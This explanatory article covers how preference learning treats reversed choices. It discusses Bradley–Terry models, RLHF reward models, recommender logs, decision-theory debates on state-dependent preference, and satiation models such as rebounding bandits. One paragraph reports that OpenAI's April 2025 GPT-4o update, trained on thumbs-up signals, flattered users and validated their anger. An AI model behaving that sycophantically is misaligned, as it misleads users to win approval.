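# Satiation and context mistaken for inconsistency in preference learning

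## How machines learn preferences from choices

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. Streaming services and online shops use it to decide what to recommend, and AI companies use it to train chatbots to give answers that people like. In each case, a person chooses from two or more options, and a program uses that choice to adjust its estimate of how much the person values each option.

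A diner eats lunch and dinner at the same cafeteria, where pizza and salad are on the menu at every meal and cost the same. The diner picks pizza at lunch and salad at dinner. This is a reversal, meaning that one person chose A over B on one occasion and B over A on another. Anyone who had seen the diner eat pizza at lunch would find the salad unremarkable. But the standard methods of preference learning assume that a person has one ranking of pizza and salad that holds at every meal, so one of the two choices looks like a mistake.

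### Rankings, scores and revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison in which a particular agent rates X above Y. A preference ordering ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Such a ranking exists only if the comparisons are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that someone who ranks pizza above salad and salad above soup also ranks pizza above soup. Philosophers usually also define preference so that nobody can prefer both pizza to salad and salad to pizza. The diner's two choices break this condition if they both express a single ranking.

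The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a preferred stamp. A dealer can trade the collector from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. The collector then has the original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. Real people may well have cyclic preferences like these, but a strong tradition in economics treats transitivity as a requirement of rationality.

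A complete and transitive ordering can usually be written as utility scores, which are numbers assigned to the options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. In the basic form of utility, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 2 for pizza and 1 for salad describe the same ranking as 200 and 1. Economists once treated utility as a quantity of pleasure, but they moved to rankings alone after Vilfredo Pareto pointed out, early in the twentieth century, that nobody could measure pleasure accurately.

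In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the method survives under the name of revealed preference. An observer watches what people choose, infers a ranking, and checks whether the choices obey the rules that a ranking implies. Under one such rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who picks pizza from a menu that includes salad must not pick salad over pizza from any other menu that offers both.

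Choosing a salad at dinner just once is enough to violate the axiom. The axiom does not refer to time, so anyone who applies it to choices made hours or days apart assumes that the person's ranking did not change in between.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Almost everyone's choices would eventually fail such a strict test, so a system learning from real data needs a rule that tolerates some contradiction. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe as a common way to allow for people whose feedback is noisy or inconsistent. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, with scores that represented playing strength, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952.

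Each option gets a score u. The chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores, d = u(A) − u(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose pizza has a score of 2 and salad a score of 1. The gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the diner will choose pizza about 73% of the time. If the two scores are equal, the gap is 0 and the chance is exactly 50%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap, and so the prediction, unchanged. Doubling the scores from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 doubles the gap and makes pizza a more likely choice. The size of the gap therefore matters, unlike in a plain ranking, and the only evidence for it is how often people choose one option over the other.

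The same formula gives the chance of a reversal. If two choices are independent, the chance that they disagree is twice the chance of A times the chance of B.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two choices disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% |

In practice the scores are unknown, so a program searches for the ones that make the observed choices most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. With only two options, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A choices to B choices. One pizza and one salad give a gap of ln(1), which is 0. A month of thirty pizza lunches and thirty salad dinners also gives 0. The fitted model then predicts pizza with a probability of 50% at every meal, although a rule based on the time of day would have predicted all sixty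 meals correctly. If the records had covered thirty lunches and only ten dinners, the gap would have been ln(3), about 1.1, and the diner would have appeared to favor pizza by three to one.

No pair of scores can represent a preference for pizza at noon and salad at night. The formula has only one quantity for each pair of options, the gap between their scores, and that gap has to reflect everything that made the choices differ. If reversals are frequent, the fitted gap shrinks toward zero and the person looks nearly indifferent, but if they are rare, the gap stays large and each reversal is treated as an unlikely accident.

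*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews an equivalent form of the model in which each option has a momentary value, equal to its fixed score plus a random term, and the person takes the option with the higher momentary value. The appeal of pizza can therefore vary from meal to meal. But each random term is drawn independently, so the draw at dinner has no connection with what the diner ate at lunch. The model thus treats error as noise in the strict sense, meaning variation in choice that is unrelated to anything the learner could have recorded.

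*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions as they apply to chatbot training: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only differences in score matter, and comparisons are independent of one another. According to the guide, these assumptions often fail in practice. The diner's choices most plainly violate independence, because the choice of dinner depends largely on what the diner had for lunch.

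The assumptions also let a program work with fewer numbers. Ten dishes make 45 possible pairs, so a table with a separate probability for each pair would need 45 numbers. Bradley–Terry uses nine, because one dish's score can be set to zero, leaving nine to estimate. The scores also let a program predict choices between dishes that nobody has compared directly. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap in score is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A should beat C 88% of the time. Both advantages matter when there are hundreds of thousands of options and most pairs are never compared. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

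An option's score doesn't have to be fixed. Fang and colleagues describe extensions in which the score varies over time, or in which known features of the occasion raise or lower it. A version that raised pizza's score at noon would fit the diner's month almost perfectly. But to estimate that increase, a program needs data on which choices were made at noon, and whether it has them depends on what the system's builders chose to record.

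### Reward models

Two kinds of learner matter most here. One is the reward model, which is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making language models more helpful and agreeable to use. Lambert describes the basic process in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human judgments about its outputs and train a reward model to predict those judgments. Finally, they have the language model write many responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

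The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Its training data consist of prompts, each with two responses, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two responses' scores into a probability that the person would make the choice they did. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other. If the data contain the same pair twice with opposite labels, the two pushes cancel when the scores are equal. The total penalty is about 1.39 at that point and about 1.63 when the scores are one point apart in either direction, so the reward model ends up with a gap of zero, as the diner's fit did.

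The judgments come from paid annotators and ordinary users. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. An annotator typically reads two responses side by side and marks a preference on a scale. An early interface at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the training step used only which response the annotator preferred. Chatbots collect judgments from users by showing two answers and asking which is better, or by offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

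User reactions of this kind can be used directly in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses "love reactions", heart emojis that users attach to a chatbot's responses. The method treats the reaction as a yes-or-no function of the conversation and the response. The paper mentions other possible signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

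The reward model receives mostly text: the prompt with any earlier turns of the conversation, the two responses, and the label. The annotator's identity is usually missing because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, developers pool many people's judgments anonymously. Two opposite labels on similar responses may therefore reflect heterogeneity, meaning stable differences between people, rather than anyone changing their mind. The date is usually missing too. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not an input to the model that learns from it. They give the example of annotators whose preferences depend on the day of the week while the learned score ignores the date.

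The annotator's recent history is also lost. Someone who has already read two hundred chatbot answers that day may judge the next one differently from someone who has read two. Lambert describes how preferences can shift over a long run of labeling while the training procedure treats the judgments as independent, and lists the size of this effect among the field's open questions.

Most of these datasets would not reveal a reversal. In *Position*, a paper on whether human feedback measures real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice and often lack timing information. They argue that the usual pipeline assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Without repeated questions, the first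 two assumptions are hard to check.

### Recommenders

The other kind of learner is the recommender system, which picks the songs, videos, products or posts that a service shows to each user. It learns from logs of what users do on the service. A typical log entry records the user, the item, the time and the action, which may be a click, a number of seconds watched, a purchase or a star rating. Ratings are the most explicit of these but also the scarcest, since few people rate everything they watch. Clicks and viewing time take no extra effort from the user to collect, but they are harder to interpret. A user who skips an item may dislike it or may never have noticed it, and a user with a long viewing time may have fallen asleep. Lambert warns against using proxies like page view time without asking how they interact with the setting that produced them.

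A basic recommender turns this log into scores by giving every user and every item a short list of numbers and multiplying the two lists together. An item's score for a given user then stays the same until engineers refit the system on newer data. The log may include timestamps that this calculation doesn't use. A program could use them to work out how long ago the user last heard a song, or what else the user played in the same session. More elaborate recommenders do take recent actions into account.

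Even models that account for the time since a user last heard a song can use only what happened on the service. If the user heard the song on the radio that morning, the time in the log is wrong. The log doesn't record mood or hunger either, and at best the hour or the choice of items hints at them indirectly. If a model ignores something the log already records, engineers can add that column. For anything the log lacks, they would have to collect new data, and it is not obvious how they would do that for mood.

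Recommender logs have one advantage over RLHF data in that they record more repeated choices. People play the same songs and open the same apps hundreds of times, so the logs contain many timestamped reversals by the same person. A log of the diner's meals would contain thirty pizzas and thirty salads, and the timestamps would make the pattern easy to see.

Without a record of lunch, the same sixty dinner choices could come from someone who picks at random or from someone who always wants a light dinner after a heavy lunch. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices estimates no preference between light and heavy dinners for either diner. That is correct for the random diner, and more data would not improve the estimate. For the other diner, the model misses a rule that recording lunch would have revealed, and a cafeteria that relied on it to prepare one dish in advance would get half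 the meals wrong. The dinner choices alone therefore don't show whether a reversal is an error or has an unrecorded cause.

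## When a reversal is not an inconsistency

The diner who eats pizza at lunch and salad at dinner has reversed a choice. Whether the two choices contradict each other depends on what the diner was choosing between. By dinner the diner had already eaten a pizza, and a second pizza in one day is a different prospect from a first. Philosophers and economists have built an argument on differences of this kind:

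1. Rules of consistency apply to options described in full, including everything the person cares about.
2. The state in which a person gets an option can be part of its description. State here means whatever about the person or the moment affects the choice.
3. So a reversal between two states breaks no rule of consistency, because the person was choosing between different options each time.

### Describing the options in full

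Decision theorists, who study how a rational person would choose, commonly accept the premise that outcomes should be fully described. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. Without some such definition, ordinary sensible choices would count as inconsistent under the rules. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, borrows an example from the philosopher James Dreier in which $100 received as a gift is a different outcome from $100 stolen. Someone who would take the gift but refuse the stolen money has not contradicted themselves about the value of $100.

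The diner's two meals involve four options once the description includes the earlier meal. At lunch the diner chose between pizza and salad, and at dinner between pizza after pizza and salad after pizza. One ranking that fits both choices, from best to worst, is pizza at lunch, salad after pizza, salad at lunch, pizza after pizza. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it doesn't rank any pair of options both ways.

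We can also describe the same behavior as a state-dependent preference, a ranking that is stable within each state but differs between states. The diner has one ranking of pizza and salad for the first meal of the day and another for the meal after a pizza. The two descriptions predict the same choices at every meal, but the single long ranking also contains comparisons that no menu offers, such as pizza at lunch against salad after pizza. Dreier calls such preferences non-practical because nobody can act on them.

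The argument does not explain a reversal that happens in the same state. The diner may still be consistent, though, since a person who finds two dishes equally good can pick either one. Payments help to distinguish indifference from inconsistency. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. A diner who pays a cent to have pizza instead of salad, and in exactly the same state pays a cent to have salad instead of pizza, is not indifferent between them.

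### Cyclic preferences and changing appetites

The money pump is a practical test of the argument. The stamp collector, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, loses money to the dealer on every round of swaps. People whose tastes depend on what they last ate might seem open to the same trick, because they will also pay to swap one thing for another and later pay to swap back.

Suppose someone has just eaten an apple and has four more to eat over the day. A fruit different from the last one is worth 60 cents to this person, and a repeat is worth 20 cents. A dealer charges 10 cents to swap an apple for an orange. Without swaps, the person eats four more apples, worth 80 cents in total. If the person swaps the first and third apples, the day's fruit is orange, apple, orange, apple. Each piece differs from the one before, so together they are worth $2.40, or $2.20 after paying the dealer. The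 dealer has made 20 cents, and the person is $1.40 better off than without the swaps.

The collector would have done better to refuse every trade, but the fruit eater would have done worse, because each payment bought a piece of fruit they enjoyed more than the one they gave up. The dealer also can't speed up the trades, because a person who has swapped an apple for an orange won't pay to swap back until after eating the orange. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *a confusion about preference orderings*, makes a similar distinction between cyclic preferences, which leave people with something worse than what they could have kept, and ending up in a state that one will later pay to leave, which is not irrational.

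Gustafsson shows that thinking ahead protects the collector from the simple version of the pump, but then gives a version that works even on a collector who thinks ahead. Adapted to the stamps, it has the dealer announce three offers in advance. The collector can first pay 10 cents to keep A and end the trading. If the collector declines, the dealer will offer B for A, and if the collector declines again, C for A. The collector would accept the last offer, having always preferred C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the collector would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for 10 cents. If the collector prefers A to B by more than 10 cents' worth, the collector pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

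In each of these money pumps, Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant. The fruit eater's preference changes between swaps, but at any one time it contains no cycle. If the fruit eater also has a stable ranking of whole days of fruit and looks ahead, the dealer has nothing to exploit.

Some state-dependent choices do fail the test. Suppose an office worker has ordered a salad for tomorrow's lunch. At eleven, hungry, the worker pays 10 cents to change the order to pizza. At one, full, the worker pays another 10 cents to change it back. The worker now has the original order and is 20 cents poorer. This reversal is a real conflict because today's hunger doesn't affect how good tomorrow's lunch will be. An option's description should include the person's state when they receive it, not when they choose it. The diner's reversal is harmless because, for an immediate meal, the two states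 are the same.

### Stable tastes and consumption capital

Satiation passes within hours or days. Other changes look more like a new taste, as when someone who used to find opera dull becomes devoted to it. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argue that even these changes can be explained without a change in taste. They propose that tastes are stable over time and similar among people, and that differences in behavior come from differences in prices and incomes, both broadly defined.

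Their explanation starts from the idea that people don't want market goods for their own sake. They use goods, time and skill to produce the things they do want, and a skill built up by past consumption is what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger the taste for it is likely to become. In Stigler and Becker's version, what the listener values is music appreciation. The amount produced depends on the hours spent listening and on the listener's music capital, which grows with past listening and education. More capital makes each hour more productive. Appreciation has no price in a shop, but it has a cost in time:

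cost of one more unit of appreciation = w / m − a

Here w is the hourly wage, which measures the value of the listener's time, and m is the appreciation that one more hour of listening produces. The last term, a, is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by building skill.

If the wage is $20 and we ignore the term *a* for simplicity, a beginner who gets two units of appreciation from an hour of music pays $10 a unit. After years of listening, an hour yields five units, and the cost falls to $4. The listener consumes more appreciation because its price has fallen, while the ranking of music against other pleasures has stayed the same. The term *a* tends to shrink with age, because fewer years remain in which to use the skill, and that pushes the cost up. Stigler and Becker expect the gain in skill to outweigh this effect at younger ages.

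Hours spent listening need not rise with experience. The beginner would need five hours to consume ten units a week. An experienced listener would need only four hours for 20 units, or eight for 40. Listening time therefore grows with experience only if consumption rises by a larger factor than the time per unit falls. A music service that tracks hours could record a fall in a listener's use while their enjoyment doubled.

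Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the reverse case. Using it runs down the relevant capital, so the same amount of euphoria requires more of the drug. A user whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost therefore uses more and more heroin.

Stigler and Becker's strongest argument is that anyone can account for any behavior by saying that tastes changed. They call such assumptions "a convenient crutch" for an analysis that has stalled. By contrast, an explanation based on costs can turn out to be wrong, because it has to obey the rule that people buy less of something when it becomes more expensive. It can also yield predictions that an appeal to taste would not. For example, they expect a permanent change in the environment to alter the habits of the young more than those of the old, even if both have the same tastes, because the old have fewer years to benefit from learning new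 ways. They concede that nobody can directly prove their thesis, which is a claim about the world, so the case for it rests on how much it explains.

Its weak point is that nobody observes music capital or euphoria directly. The explanation can be tested when the capital depends on something measurable, such as hours of past listening, but it is no better than assuming that tastes changed if an economist may choose whatever hidden quantity fits. The philosopher Richard Bradley made this objection in 2009, arguing that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the shifts in taste they replace, with no more evidence behind them.

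Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats a change of preference as a matter of judgment, of making up one's mind, whereas the usual approach derives it from fixed desires and new information. The model takes a change in some of a person's preferences as given and works out how the others must change to stay consistent with them. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, finds this model unrealistic and argues that it leaves out an important way in which preferences change. In Dietrich and List's (2011) approach, an option has many features, and a person's preferences shift when different features begin to matter to them.

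On any of these accounts, the convert to opera has a new ranking that does not contradict the old one, because rules like transitivity apply to the preferences a person holds at one time. Stigler and Becker's dispute with Bradley matters more for prediction. If a reversal comes from a passing state, old choices remain good evidence of what the person will want when that state returns. But if the person's ranking has changed for good, old choices are misleading, and a program should give them less weight.

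### When any difference could count

Bradley's complaint about ad hoc assumptions applies to the whole argument from fully described options. If every difference between two occasions may enter the description, nobody's choices can be inconsistent. The stamp collector could split stamp A into two options, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The collector then prefers the first of these to B, B to C, and C to the second, which is no longer a cycle. The same kind of split removes any cycle. Reversals over time are even easier to excuse, since pizza on Tuesday always differs from pizza on Wednesday in its date. A program that treated pizza on each date as a separate option would need a new score for it every day and would have no data for estimating tomorrow's.

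Filipović reports that the philosopher John Broome addressed this problem by treating two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But when offered a choice between mountaineering and home, Maurice goes mountaineering, because staying home would then be cowardly. On Broome's view, cowardice makes staying home worse, so Maurice may count "home" and "home as a coward" as two outcomes, which makes his preferences transitive.

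Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of the feelings each pairing stirs up in him. Those feelings have no bearing on the return, so by Broome's rule Fiat is the same option in both pairings and Herb's preferences really are cyclic. The rule also sensibly treats two pizzas as different options when having just eaten one affects how much a person will enjoy the next, but not when only the date differs. Gustafsson adopts much the same rule, counting two outcomes as one exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them.

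Filipović doubts that anyone can apply the rule without a further theory of which reasons are good ones. Suppose Maurice chooses the mountains because he would otherwise spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings about Fiat are not. If it isn't, Maurice has to ignore something that matters to him, and rules of consistency alone can't justify that. Filipović suggests describing options coarsely, as things people can trade, and accepting that transitivity is not a universal requirement. That avoids arbitrary distinctions but leaves reasonable people like Maurice with cyclic preferences.

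Preferences that depend on the available options can leave a person open to a dealer who charges for each swap. Maurice, booked on a mountaineering trip, pays to swap it for Rome and pays again to stay home. The dealer then offers the mountaineering trip again. Staying home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and is back where he started. Broome replies that the dealer has, in effect, stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him, since the new offer spoiled the evening at home that Maurice had paid for. Filipović answers that Maurice still lost the money, and that the dealer used no trick or secret knowledge. The fruit eater's defense doesn't depend on who is right, because the fruit eater finishes the day better off.

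The economist Amartya Sen went further than Broome, arguing in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of Sen's examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. This reverses the guest's choice between the small and medium slices and violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, but it makes sense given the norm that taking the largest slice is rude.

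A menu can also carry information. In an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. The customer doesn't want frog's legs, but takes them as a sign that the kitchen can probably cook a steak well.

Making the menu part of each option would restore consistency, but only because no choice could then violate rules like the weak axiom. Those rules compare a person's choices when the same options appear on different menus. If "medium slice beside a small one" and "medium slice beside a large one" are different options, no option ever appears on two menus.

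A better description names the feature that the menu changes. For the guest, that feature is being the largest slice on offer, and a slice on any menu can have it. Gustafsson treats Maurice's case the same way, arguing that Maurice may reasonably care about the cowardice, not the list of alternatives. This kind of description can also be used to predict choices nobody has yet observed. If the host puts out four slices, the guest should take the second largest. Describing each slice by the full list of slices on its menu would give no basis for predicting the guest's choice from a new menu.

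### Which states to admit

A program that learns from choices can test whether a proposed state helps to predict what people choose, but it can't judge whether cowardice or silliness justifies a preference. This suggests a working criterion under which a state counts if someone can specify it in advance, it follows a law, and it predicts new choices.

Specifying a state in advance means saying how to identify it without looking at the choice it is meant to explain. "Hours since the last pizza" meets this requirement, but "being in a salad mood" doesn't if the only sign of the mood is that the diner ordered salad. Following a law means that the state has a regular effect whenever it occurs. A recent pizza might make another one less appealing by an amount that fades over the next day, whereas a calendar date occurs only once and so can't show a regular effect. States must also predict new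 choices because, with enough candidates, one will fit last month's dinners by luck. A state that fits by luck is unlikely to predict next month's dinners, and statistical tests can measure how accurate its predictions are.

The diner's lunch meets all three conditions. Stigler and Becker's music capital meets them when it represents recorded hours of listening, but not when an economist infers it only from the change in behavior it is supposed to explain.

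This criterion is more permissive than Broome's. Herb's choices depend on which two shares he is looking at, and a program that recorded the pairing would predict every one of them. It would predict the office worker's switch to pizza just as reliably if it recorded the worker's hunger at eleven. Both people's choices have a discoverable cause and are not noise, but a dealer could still take money from either person. Whether a system that can predict such choices should also act on them depends on what is good for Herb or the office worker.

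## Satiation and the recommender that ignores it

Satiation is a temporary drop in how much a person values an option after recently consuming it or something similar. For example, a diner who turns down a second pizza at dinner may want pizza again by the weekend.

Satiation differs from dislike because it wears off with time, whereas someone who dislikes pizza will still refuse it after a month without any. It also differs from boredom with a whole session, which switching to another item doesn't cure. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026), which tests recommenders on simulated users, gives each user a starting fatigue budget for the session. Every action uses up some of the budget, more of it when the page is dull, and the user leaves when it runs out. Moving to a different kind of item never refills it.

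People might also switch because they enjoy change itself, even if they still like the old option just as much. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein tested the effect of pace in three experiments in *Is variety the spice of life?*. When people consumed continuously, they preferred a variety of items to repeats of a single item they liked better. At a slower pace, they preferred the repeats. Satiation explains the change, because a longer gap lets their liking for the favorite recover. A taste for variety itself would give them a reason to switch at either pace. At the slower pace, people also overestimated how much variety they would want.

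Marketing researchers usually call switching among familiar products "variety seeking". The thesis *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior* argues that they have applied the term loosely to several different phenomena.

### The soft-drink diaries

*A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior* (McAlister, 1981; published in a journal in 1982) presents an early model of satiation, based on people's records of what they drank. It opens with a diary that lists Coke on Monday and Tuesday, Dr Pepper on Wednesday, 7-Up on Thursday, Pepsi on Friday and club soda on Saturday. Only the 7-Up was a change of pace. Dr Pepper was cheap on Wednesday, Coke was unavailable on Friday, and the club soda was mixed with Scotch.

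Many researchers at the time treated such changes of pace as random. In a 1972 experiment that McAlister describes, people chose the soft drink they had named as their favorite only about half the time, although the experimenters had controlled for price and circumstances. Frank Bass, one of the experimenters, later attributed the switching to a "stochastic element in the brain". McAlister proposed that much of the switching resulted from what the person had drunk before.

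In McAlister's model, each drink is a bundle of attributes such as sweetness and carbonation. A person carries a stock of each attribute, which rises with every drink and shrinks between drinks as the body processes it or the memory fades. For each attribute there is also an ideal stock, and a drink appeals to the person more the closer it would bring the stocks to their ideals. With the signs arranged so that higher is better, the rule is:

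appeal = −Σ w × (stock + amount in the drink − ideal)²

The sum runs over the attributes, and w is the importance of each one. Suppose the ideal stock of sweetness is 6 and the current stock is 5. The best drink is then a nearly unsweetened soda, with a sweetness of 1. If the stock halves each day and the person drinks nothing for two days, the stock falls to 1.25 and the best drink has a sweetness of 4.75, although the person's ideal is still 6.

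An earlier model kept a separate stock for each brand, so four straight colas from other brands would reduce the appeal of a Coke no more than four lemon-lime sodas would. With stocks of attributes instead, drinking one soda also reduces the appeal of similar ones.

McAlister tested the model on 36 business students at the University of Washington over 81 days in late 1978. Twice a week, the students ranked ten soft drinks by how much they wanted each one at that moment and listed what they had drunk since the last report. They also rated the drinks on five attributes, and McAlister added a sixth, whether the drink was a cola. McAlister estimated each student's ideals and importance weights from the first 50 days of data, then used the model to predict what the student drank over the last 30 days. These predictions were compared with those from two versions of the model without stocks, one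 using the student's first ranking and the other using the average of all the rankings.

The model with stocks did better on every measure, including the share of later choices it predicted correctly. Its advantage in matching the students' rankings was statistically significant at the 1% level. It did better even though McAlister had no estimate of how fast the stocks shrink and assumed that half of every stock remained after each day for every student. Sarigöllü (1998), in *Satiation and switching*, later estimated that rate from purchase data for the first time. The diaries come from a small group of students, but they show that past drinks help predict the next one. It is harder to tell whether satiation in particular caused the switching.

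McAlister also showed that when a researcher ignores the stocks, the importance weights are still correct, but each estimated ideal is too low by exactly the current stock. The student with an ideal of 6 and a stock of 5 appears to have an ideal of 1. Asking what people like "in general" gives a steadier answer, but it is too low by the average stock. A company that relied on that answer might offer a moderately sweet drink to someone who alternates between very sweet and unsweetened drinks and rarely wants anything in between.

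### A law of decline and recovery

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, turned satiation into a problem for a recommender that has to act. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward from its pick. In the usual version, each option's average reward stays fixed. In a rebounding bandit it falls each time the program picks the option and climbs back while the option rests:

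s(t) = γ × [s(t−1) + u(t−1)]

reward = b − λ × s(t)

Here s is the satiation with one item, and u is 1 if the program served that item at the previous step and 0 otherwise. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The item's reward is b when satiation is zero, and each unit of satiation lowers it by λ. The full model adds random noise to the satiation.

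A music service has two equally good songs, each with b = 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 2. The first play of a song earns 3. If the service plays the same song again, satiation is 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5 and the reward is 2. The next two plays earn 1.5 and 1.25, and the reward approaches 1 as the song keeps repeating.

| Policy | Average satiation with the song played | Long-run reward per play |
|---|---|---|
| Always play the same song | 1 | 1 |
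| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 2 |
| Alternate strictly | 0.33 | 2.33 |

Under the coin toss, each song plays half the time, so its average satiation s satisfies s = 0.5 × (s + 0.5), which gives s = 0.5. Under alternation, each song rests for one step between plays. Its satiation is 1/3 when it plays, rises to 2/3 just afterwards, and falls back to 1/3 during the rest.

Suppose the listener chooses the songs. Someone who always picks the song that appeals more at the moment will alternate and get a reward of 2.33 per play. Each song will make up half the log, so a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each song one fixed score, will score them equally, as if the listener were indifferent. That is correct when both songs are fresh, but the model can't represent the value of a rest, so it gives the service no reason to alternate. A service that picks songs by coin toss lowers the reward by a third of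 a unit per play, and one that breaks ties by playing the first song on its list lowers it from 2.33 to 1.

A tiny difference in the counts can have the same effect. If the log holds 51 plays of one song and 50 of the other, the fitted gap is ln(51/50), or about 0.02. A service that always plays the higher-scoring song would then play the same one forever.

If the service detects the falling reward, it may misclassify satiation as dislike. After a long run of plays, the song's reward is 1, the same as a mediocre song's. One step of rest would raise it to 2, two steps to 2.5 and three to 2.75, but a service that has dropped the song will never observe this recovery.

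### When waiting pays

A service that knows the law could follow a greedy policy, which plays whichever song has the highest reward at that moment, with satiation taken into account. Leqi and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal when all the songs share the same b, γ and λ and there is no noise. In that case it plays the songs in rotation. Each pair of plays of the same song lowers the total reward by λγⁿ, where n is the number of steps between them, and rotation keeps the total loss as low as possible. The service doesn't need to know the three numbers, because the rotation is the same whatever they are.

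When the items differ, delaying a repeat of the favorite can increase the total value. Suppose a listener's favorite song is worth 2.75 when fresh and another song is worth 2, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 for both, and there is time for three plays. The greedy policy plays the favorite for 2.75 and then again for 2.25, which is still more than the other song's 2. By the third play both songs are worth 2, so the total is 7. Playing the other song between two plays of the favorite gives 2.75 + 2 + 2.5 = 7.25. The second play is worth 0.25 less than under the greedy policy, but the third is worth 0.5 more.

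The same reasoning applies to online advertising, where companies bid for each chance to show someone an ad. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024) points out that showing an ad now lowers the value of showing another soon after. If similar chances will come soon, a bidder should value the current one at less than its immediate expected return.

The best sequence is hard to find because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Leqi and colleagues therefore also study a policy that plans a limited number of steps at a time. In a simulation with five items and 30 steps, a standard solver took 1,610 seconds to find the best full sequence. Planning in windows of up to 15 steps took no more than two seconds and achieved a similar total reward.

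### Explore, estimate, plan

A real service would have to learn γ and λ from data. The algorithm that Leqi and colleagues propose starts by playing each item many times in a row and recording how far its reward has fallen below the first one. For the songs above, and without noise, the rewards are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, so the falls are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each fall is a straight-line function of the one before it:

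next fall = γ × current fall + λγ

The line through the points (0, 1), (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.75) has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1. The slope is γ, and the intercept divided by the slope is λ, so γ = 0.5 and λ = 2. With noisy data, the algorithm uses the best-fitting line, and the errors in its estimates shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of plays. It then plans the remaining steps, one window at a time, as if the estimates were exact.

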